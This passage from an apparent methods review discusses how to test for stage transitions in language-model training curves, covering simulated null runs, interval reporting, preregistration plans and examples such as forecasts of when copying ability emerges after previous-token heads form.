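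The study is better at showing how weak the evidence for a spurt was than at showing that most children had none. It counted a child without strong evidence for the logistic curve as having no spurt, even if the two curves fitted about equally well. For seven of the 20 children, the logistic curve explained none of the variation, while the quadratic explained between 14% and 68%. In some of these cases, the fitting program may have failed to find a good logistic curve.

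Correlated data also affect the comparison. Ganger and Brent smoothed the learning rate over nine words, so neighbouring values share most of their data, but the formula for the probability ratio treats these values as independent. If one curve's typical error is 5% smaller than the other's, the ratio is about 101 to 1 with 90 independent points but only 1.7 to 1 with ten. Allowing for the correlation would probably have left even fewer clear spurts.

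Adolph and colleagues point out that if there is no spurt, theories of a sudden mental change have nothing to explain. Even a real spurt could happen without such a change. HeraldNet's *Why toddlers start talking so suddenly* (2007) reports psychologist Bob McMurray's argument that children learn many words at once, and that the pace picks up when they have mastered enough easy words to tackle more of the harder ones. A network that learns many tasks in parallel could speed up in a similar way without any change in how it learns.

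### Simulated training curves with no transition

Researchers can make a similar comparison for networks by running their stage detector on simulated curves that have no transition. They fit a simple smooth curve, such as a quadratic in the logarithm of the step, to the real measurements. Then they simulate many runs at the same checkpoints by adding noise to this curve that has the same size and correlation as the real noise. Finally, they apply the whole procedure, including the smoothing, the penalty and any rule for picking the most interesting boundary, to each simulated run.

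If the detector usually finds five stages in the simulated runs, finding five in the real run is no evidence of stages. The detector could well find that many in the simulated runs, because changepoint algorithms that assume constant levels divide a smooth ramp into several stages, and hidden Markov models have also divided smooth training into several stages.

The simulated runs also give a p-value. The analyst chooses a score, such as the size of the largest jump, and counts how many of B simulated runs score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

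(1 + count) / (B + 1).

If four of 100 simulated runs score at least as high as the real run, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this formula for testing explanations of networks and notes that it is valid for any number of simulations. With 20 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. This guarantee assumes that the simulated runs follow the null hypothesis, which a fitted smooth curve only approximates. A curve that is too flexible would follow the transition and put it into every simulated run, while one that is too stiff could make ordinary curvature look like a transition. It therefore makes sense to try several smooth curves.

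The paper argues more broadly that researchers should test an explanation against an explicit alternative account of what the network is doing. The choice of alternative made a large difference in its experiments, where the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model. The classifiers for every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on the same layer in 100 copies of the network with random weights. Some of the information was probably available from the words themselves, without anything the network had learned.

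For a claim about stages, the relevant comparison is a network that learned the same things gradually. A network with random weights is too weak a comparison, because any trained network will differ from it. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints is also too weak, because even a steady rise would look significant against the shuffled order. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not ask for such tests in exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, so researchers can propose a boundary from a single curve as long as they present it as a proposal.

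Simulations can also show what a detector would miss. An analyst can add a jump of known size at different steps of the smooth curves and count how often the detector finds it. If it finds an early jump in only 10% of runs, its failure to report an early boundary is weak evidence that the network has none.

### Reporting a boundary as an interval

A single step number doesn't show three sources of uncertainty, which can differ greatly in size: the gap between checkpoints, the differences between seeds, and the effect of the analyst's settings. For the LLC boundary at step 6,500, the analysed checkpoints were 100 steps apart, but a change in a sampling setting may have moved the boundary by about 1,000 steps. For the first transition of the 160-million-weight PolyPythias model, the spread across seeds was zero, but its timing is still uncertain by the 1,000 steps between checkpoints.

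A simple way to combine the three is to repeat the analysis for every seed and every reasonable setting, record the checkpoints on either side of each boundary, and report the interval from the earliest of these checkpoints to the latest. Suppose the main analysis puts a boundary between steps 3,000 and 4,000, the other seeds widen the range to 2,000–5,000, and other settings widen it to 2,000–8,000. A paper could then report a boundary between steps 2,000 and 8,000, state that the settings add the most uncertainty, and give the share of analyses that found no boundary.

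This range is not a confidence interval, because the settings are not a random sample and adding more of them can only widen it. Carrington and Fearnhead describe formal statistical methods that return a set of intervals, each of which must contain a change at a chosen significance level. These intervals account for noise if the assumptions about the noise hold, but they do not account for the choice of measure.

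When the order of two changes matters, the analyst should calculate the delay between them within each seed before combining the results. Suppose that in one seed, change A falls between steps 2,000 and 3,000 and change B between 4,000 and 5,000, while in another seed, A falls between 5,000 and 6,000 and B between 7,000 and 8,000. The combined intervals, 2,000 to 6,000 for A and 4,000 to 8,000 for B, overlap, so on their own they don't show which change came first. But in both seeds, B came between 1,000 and 3,000 steps after A.

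## Fixing the checkpoints and the analysis in advance

A test on held-out seeds is valid only if the researchers settle the analysis before they look at those seeds, and readers usually cannot check that they did. Preregistration lets readers check, because the researchers record their hypotheses and analysis rules before examining the relevant data, in a dated document that they cannot later alter. In Gelman and Loken's notation, this changes the test from T(y; φ(y)) to T(y; φ), since the researchers make the analysis choices φ before they see the data y.

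Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed preregistration for natural language processing (NLP). They recommend depositing the plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they report each change and the reason for it. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive and found only four papers that mentioned preregistration.

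### What a checkpoint study has to fix

A plan for a checkpoint study should list the exact training steps to analyse, because a phrase such as "late in training" lets researchers pick a flattering checkpoint. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* averaged results over the second half of training because the differences between training methods, typically a few points, were smaller than the ordinary variation between checkpoints of a single run. It also checked that its conclusions did not depend on that window.

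The plan should also name the seeds and forbid adding more once anyone has seen a result. Suppose an analyst trains five seeds and claims a burst of improvement if all five show one, which happens by chance 3.1% of the time. Otherwise, the analyst trains three more and claims a burst if at least seven of the eight show one. Seven or more of eight seeds would show a burst by chance 3.5% of the time, but the chance of passing at either stage is 5.1%, and each further round would raise it again.

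The researchers then have to define the measure and the event, such as the first checkpoint at which a score passes 0.3. If they use a detector, they should record every setting, including the software's defaults. They also need to decide how close together two events must be to count as simultaneous, and how to handle damaged files, extreme values and runs in which the event never happens. Finally, they should state which result would count against the hypothesis.

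### A specimen plan

The following plan tests whether a component, the previous-token head, forms before a behaviour, the copying of repeated sequences.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | In models with Pythia's design and 160 million weights, a previous-token head forms before the model can copy a repeated random sequence. |
| Runs | Train ten new runs, with seeds 101 to 110. Add no runs after scoring begins. |
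| Checkpoint grid | Save every 20 steps from step 0 to step 3,000, using the learning-rate schedule of the full 143,000-step run. |
| Component measure | On 500 fixed random sequences, find the average share of attention that each head gives to the preceding token. Use the highest value among the heads. |
| Behaviour measure | Show each sequence twice in a row. Subtract the loss on the second copy from the loss on the first. |
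| Events | Date the component to the first value of at least 0.3 and the behaviour to the first difference of at least 0.5 nats. Each must stay above its threshold for the next two checkpoints. Use no smoothing and no changepoint algorithm. |
| Ties | Treat dates 40 steps apart or less as simultaneous. |
| Outliers and missing events | Replace a checkpoint only if its file is damaged, and keep all other values. If only the behaviour appears by step 3,000, count it as first. If the behaviour never appears, count the run as undecided. |
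| Supports the claim | The component comes first in at least nine of the ten runs. |
| Counts against the claim | The behaviour comes first in two or more runs. |
| Any other result | Report the order as unresolved. |
| Already known | In public Pythia models, the head has formed by step 512 and copying appears by step 1,000. |

If both orders were equally likely, the component would come first in nine or more runs only 1.1% of the time. Requiring eight would raise this to 5.5%.

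This plan deliberately sets a high threshold for the component and a low one for the behaviour, which makes it harder to find that the component appears first. The reverse could make the component appear first even if the two developed together. A positive result would therefore be hard to dismiss, but a negative one would be less clear, because it could result from the behaviour's lower threshold. The ten runs would take 30,000 training steps in total, about a fifth of one full Pythia run.

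### Forecasts tested on new runs

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used the same component and behaviour to make predictions during training. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers of identical design on an artificial language, each with a different seed. An alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. The predicted event occurred when the model's copy advantage, a measure of how well it copies repeated random sequences, reached 2 nats at two evaluations in a row.

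The event came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run, and the alarm preceded it by a median of 975 steps. Runs with earlier alarms tended to have earlier events, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would mean the same order). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its alarm came a median of only 50 steps before the event.

Howe then froze the forecast that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, saved it in a public code repository, and trained new runs of a kind not used to develop the rule. In the first blind test, the network was wider and the text contained less repetition. The event fell inside the interval in all ten runs, and Howe had set the pass mark at seven. A rule that was right half the time would get at least seven right 17% of the time and all ten right 0.1% of the time. In the second blind test, on a new artificial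 language, the event fell inside the interval in nine of ten runs. Each test also included three runs that could not learn to copy, and none of them set off the alarm.

Howe also registered a test designed to make the rule fail. It used a new language in which knowing the previous token helped the model even without any repetition. In ten runs where the model could not learn to copy, the head still formed and the alarm went off every time. The head can therefore form without copying ever developing, even if it reliably forms before copying in ordinary runs. A stricter alarm, which also required an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms on those ten runs.

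The fixed delay failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which made the delay 2.27 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe noticed that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event. Howe labelled this pattern exploratory and made a new forecast, that the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. Howe fixed this forecast before testing it on five new runs at another learning rate, and all five events fell within the range.

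This forecast is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it gives an interval of 1,375 steps instead of 300. The original 30 runs differed by only 1,750 steps, so at a single learning rate the forecast would be little help in predicting which run learns first.

### A frozen definition that broke

Howe's first rule dated an event in a public model to the point at which a measure reached half of its maximum for that run. The rule failed on one Pythia model because of a single extreme value late in training. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 9 at step 1,000 and stays there, except for one reading of 20 at step 120,000. Half of the maximum is 10, so the rule dates the event to step 120,000, which is 119,000 steps after the ability appeared. The program gives no error message because it has applied the rule correctly.

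Howe had already run into the same problem in earlier experiments and replaced the rule with fixed thresholds of 0.10 for the head and 2 nats for copying. A late outlier cannot change when a measurement first crosses a fixed threshold. Researchers can also apply a fixed threshold during training, before they know the maximum.

Absolute criteria also have a weakness, because the same level can mean different things in different models. A model that guesses evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, so an improvement of 2 nats is 18% of the most it could gain. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, the same improvement would be 48%.

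Howe changed the definition after seeing the Pythia curves, so those curves could no longer be used to test it. Howe therefore fixed the new criteria and applied them to OLMo and OLMo 2, two model families the project had not examined before.

### Leads measured between public checkpoints

In both families, the head came before copying, as Howe had predicted. Howe describes the leads as running from 8 to 12 billion tokens in OLMo and from 1 to 21 billion in OLMo 2. Each range starts at a checkpoint with the head but not the ability to copy, and ends at the first checkpoint with both. The table shows how long the actual leads could have been, in billions of tokens.

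| Model | Head formed | Copying passed 2 nats | Lead between the reported dates | Possible lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | by 1.07 | 1.07 to 2.10 | about 1 | 0 to 2.1 |
| OLMo | 4 to 8 | 8 to 12 | 4 | 0 to 8 |
| OLMo 2 | by 1 | 1 to 21 | 20 | 0 to 21 |

The OLMo row assumes that Howe also tested the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens and found no head there. According to Ai2's model card for the original OLMo 1B, its checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 4 billion tokens, so the checkpoints at 8 and 12 billion are adjacent and the reported lead is one checkpoint interval.

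For OLMo 2, the figure of 21 billion tokens is even less informative about timing. If this model learned to copy as early as Pythia did, the real lead was at most about 2 billion tokens. The retrained OLMo 2 run from allenai has nine checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 9,000, inside the gap that ends at 21 billion tokens. Testing them could show when the model learned to copy to within about 2 billion tokens, although this run is not identical to the original.

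Howe calls these leads "ordinal", meaning they show order but not duration. The order is clear in OLMo 2, where copying was absent at 1 billion tokens (−0.14 nats). In OLMo, the order depends on the threshold, because the model already had a copy advantage of 0.71 nats at 8 billion tokens, which would count as copying under the specimen plan's threshold of 0.5 nats.

The grid also limits what Howe can conclude from five Pythia models that learned to copy at "the same" 2.1 billion tokens. All five did so between steps 512 and 1,000, so one could have taken nearly twice as long as another. Howe adds that public models offer only one run per design, which rules out comparing seeds. The ten-seed Pythia models are an exception, and *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* uses them to study a copying task. But if those runs also learn to copy between steps 512 and 1,000, the public checkpoints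 cannot show the order in which they learned.

### The Natural Ungrokking register

Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, registered predictions about abilities that a model learns and then loses in the same run. They trained small language models with 11.5 million weights for 4,400 steps. One model learned to continue openings such as "Sue cried because" with "she", and by step 925 it was right on 94% of test items. By step 3,500 it was right on almost none, although the training text had not changed.

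Li and Sreedhar kept their predictions in a version-controlled document, froze the first version, and added later changes as dated amendments. Their definitions leave little to judgement. They average accuracy over three neighbouring checkpoints and say that a rule has "emerged" if this average reaches 0.8. The final score is the mean of the last 10% of evaluations. A rule that emerged but has a final score of 0.6 or below is "displaced", and one whose accuracy still varies by 0.2 or more near the end is "unstable".

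| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Predictions that passed | 22 |
| Predictions that failed | 12 |
| Predictions they could not score | 8 |
| Results named in advance as fatal to a claim | 7, of which 2 occurred |

One failed prediction, about public models, missed by 0.008. Without the register, it would have been easy to call that a success. But the pass rate of 22 out of 34 doesn't measure how good the theory is, because the predictions differ greatly in difficulty.

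The register also included the rules for calling a prediction unscoreable, which made it harder to use that category to hide failures. For example, if an edit to the training text damaged unrelated abilities, Li and Sreedhar had to discard the prediction for that edit. They did this in one case where the prediction would have been correct.

They used seeds 42, 43 and 44 for the main study and set aside seeds 1042 to 1044 before training any model with them. They trained 18 models with the reserved seeds but had not evaluated any of them when they submitted the paper. They plan to score these runs once to test two registered predictions. This protects the future test well, but the published results still depend on the first three seeds. The extra training took about 8 GPU-hours, compared with about 28 for the rest.

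Even this register was missing a threshold. Li and Sreedhar predicted that unrelated abilities would stay "within noise" of their usual level, but they defined this as a difference of at most 0.05 only when they came to score the prediction. They chose the number before calculating the result, and they recorded the decision.

### Arguments for and against registration

Although anyone can repeat a cheap experiment, Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that cheap experiments need registration most, because their low cost makes an unreported search easy.

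To illustrate this, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the results ranged from a reversed effect to one stronger than people usually show. A researcher could report three models with a human-like effect and call this a robustness check, without mentioning the others.

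Vaccaro also responds to the view, close to Rubin's recommendation, that publishing code is enough. Published code lets others repeat the final analysis, but it does not show how many analyses came before it.

In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) worry mainly that preregistration would favour confirmatory research, which tests existing hypotheses, over exploration. They cite a study of a multilingual model that found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known in advance which comparisons would be interesting. If reviewers trust registered work more, supervisors may steer students away from such open-ended studies.

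The usual reply to calls for registration is that exploratory work only needs to be labeled as exploratory. Li and Sreedhar, in *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, screened many abilities in a small model and found that three of eight structural ones rose and then collapsed in all five seeds. Nobody would have known in advance which three to name. Søgaard and colleagues want researchers to be able to reclassify a registered study as exploratory, which would also remove one reason to keep searching for a confirmation.

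Researchers can also get around registration by looking at the data first. Søgaard and colleagues imagine the physician Hippocrates examining ten wounded soldiers, dropping the hypothesis that fits badly, and registering only the other one, which would be a "post-diction" instead of a prediction. Vaccaro's template calls for researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many versions they tried. Researchers could lie about this, but honest ones would have to record a search they might otherwise not mention.

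The date on a plan can also be weak evidence. Howe's plans are in the project's own public repository, and Howe acknowledges that no third party timestamped them. Git, a common version-control program, normally takes the date of a change from the author's computer. Depositing a hash of the plan with an outside service would give stronger evidence that it existed by a given date.

A researcher who trains new runs could still train them secretly before registering. One way to prevent this is to commit to seeds that nobody knows yet, such as numbers calculated from a future lottery draw.

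Søgaard and colleagues would require registration only where mistakes have serious consequences, because NLP researchers can usually repeat one another's work quickly. This argument is weaker for checkpoint studies, because repeating an analysis on the same public checkpoints also repeats any chance effects of that training run, and training a large model again may be too expensive. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that the training of very large language models may need registration.

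### When the curves are already public

Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend registering a study even if its dataset is public, as long as the researchers have not seen the model's outputs or scores. For public checkpoints, published papers often contain those scores. Xu's June 2026 study had charted previous-token and induction heads in Pythia and OLMo before Howe's paper appeared. Howe had not tested OLMo before, but the order in which the heads form was also easy to predict from theory, since induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Correctly predicting that order is therefore weaker evidence than correctly forecasting when the heads will form in new runs.

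Inventing a new measure only partly solves the problem, because anyone who knows that Pythia's induction heads form before step 1,000 can guess that a related score will jump there too. Fixing the analysis in advance still limits the choice of thresholds and settings, but the predicted timing of the jump would not be surprising.

Held-out seeds are better if nobody has published their curves. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* used two of its three runs to build a forecast and the third to test it, then rotated the roles. The researchers state that they refined the design after collecting some of the data and did not preregister the study. The rotation stops the forecast from fitting the test run directly, but it cannot correct for design choices the researchers made after seeing those runs.

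Wang and colleagues instead hid the settings of 12 of their 139 training runs from the analysts as a "blind audit". Blinding makes it harder for analysts to let their expectations shape how they interpret a curve, even if they have to make some decisions after seeing it, but it does not limit how many analyses they try.

For small models, the clearest solution is to train new runs. Howe did all of the work on one consumer graphics card, and each of Li and Sreedhar's runs took about half an hour. For a large model that a company will train only once, researchers could register a plan before the company releases the checkpoints.

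A plan can also allow for decisions that depend on early results. *A primer on Adaptive Preregistration* recommends registering a decision tree, which lists the quantity the researchers need to know, how they will measure it, and what they will do in response to each result. The specimen plan could include a branch in which, if three or more runs are ties, the researchers retrain them from the same seeds and save every 5 steps.

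When researchers think of a new question partway through a study, they can add a dated amendment before collecting the data that will answer it. Li and Sreedhar had tried and failed to restore the lost pronoun rule by adding supporting sentences throughout training. They then wondered whether about a third of those sentences had come too late, so they registered an amendment and trained three new models with all the extra sentences before step 2,400. None of the models recovered the rule. Li and Sreedhar wrote the amendment in response to known results, but they had not yet run the new models, so they could still make a real prediction about them.

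### What a plan cannot repair

Registering an analysis in advance cannot reveal a transition that the checkpoints are too widely spaced to capture. For example, a test of whether the weight pattern of Pythia's previous-token heads settles before the heads' behaviour will show both settling at the same public checkpoint, however carefully researchers register it. Researchers can avoid registering such a test by working out beforehand which results are possible with the available checkpoints.

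*Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows part of this process by listing the public models the researchers rejected and why. They needed enough checkpoints around step 1,000. SmolLM3's checkpoints were 40,000 steps (about 94 billion tokens) apart, and Olmo 3 had none between steps 0 and 1,000. They chose Pythia and OLMo 2, although Pythia also has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000.

A rule fixed in advance can also be a bad one, as the half-of-maximum rule was. Howe registered rank correlation as the only way to compare the previous-token alarm with the training loss. The two tied on this measure, although one gave about 20 times as much warning, and Howe concluded that the registered comparison was "wrong as designed". Li and Sreedhar registered a program to count how often the training text supported each rule. The program found no examples with girls' names in their web text because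 it could recognise only single-token names.

Researchers could catch some of these errors by trying the whole analysis on simulated curves or old runs before freezing it. Li and Sreedhar did this for their main experiment on editing the training text. They wrote a second scoring program from the registered text alone and required it to agree with the first on artificial data. However, the two programs could agree even if the registered rule measured the wrong thing.

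Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, point out that a registered analysis is still only one of many possible analyses. A stage boundary could pass its registered test but disappear under an equally reasonable smoothing setting. Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set of settings and a rule for combining the results, then reporting every result.
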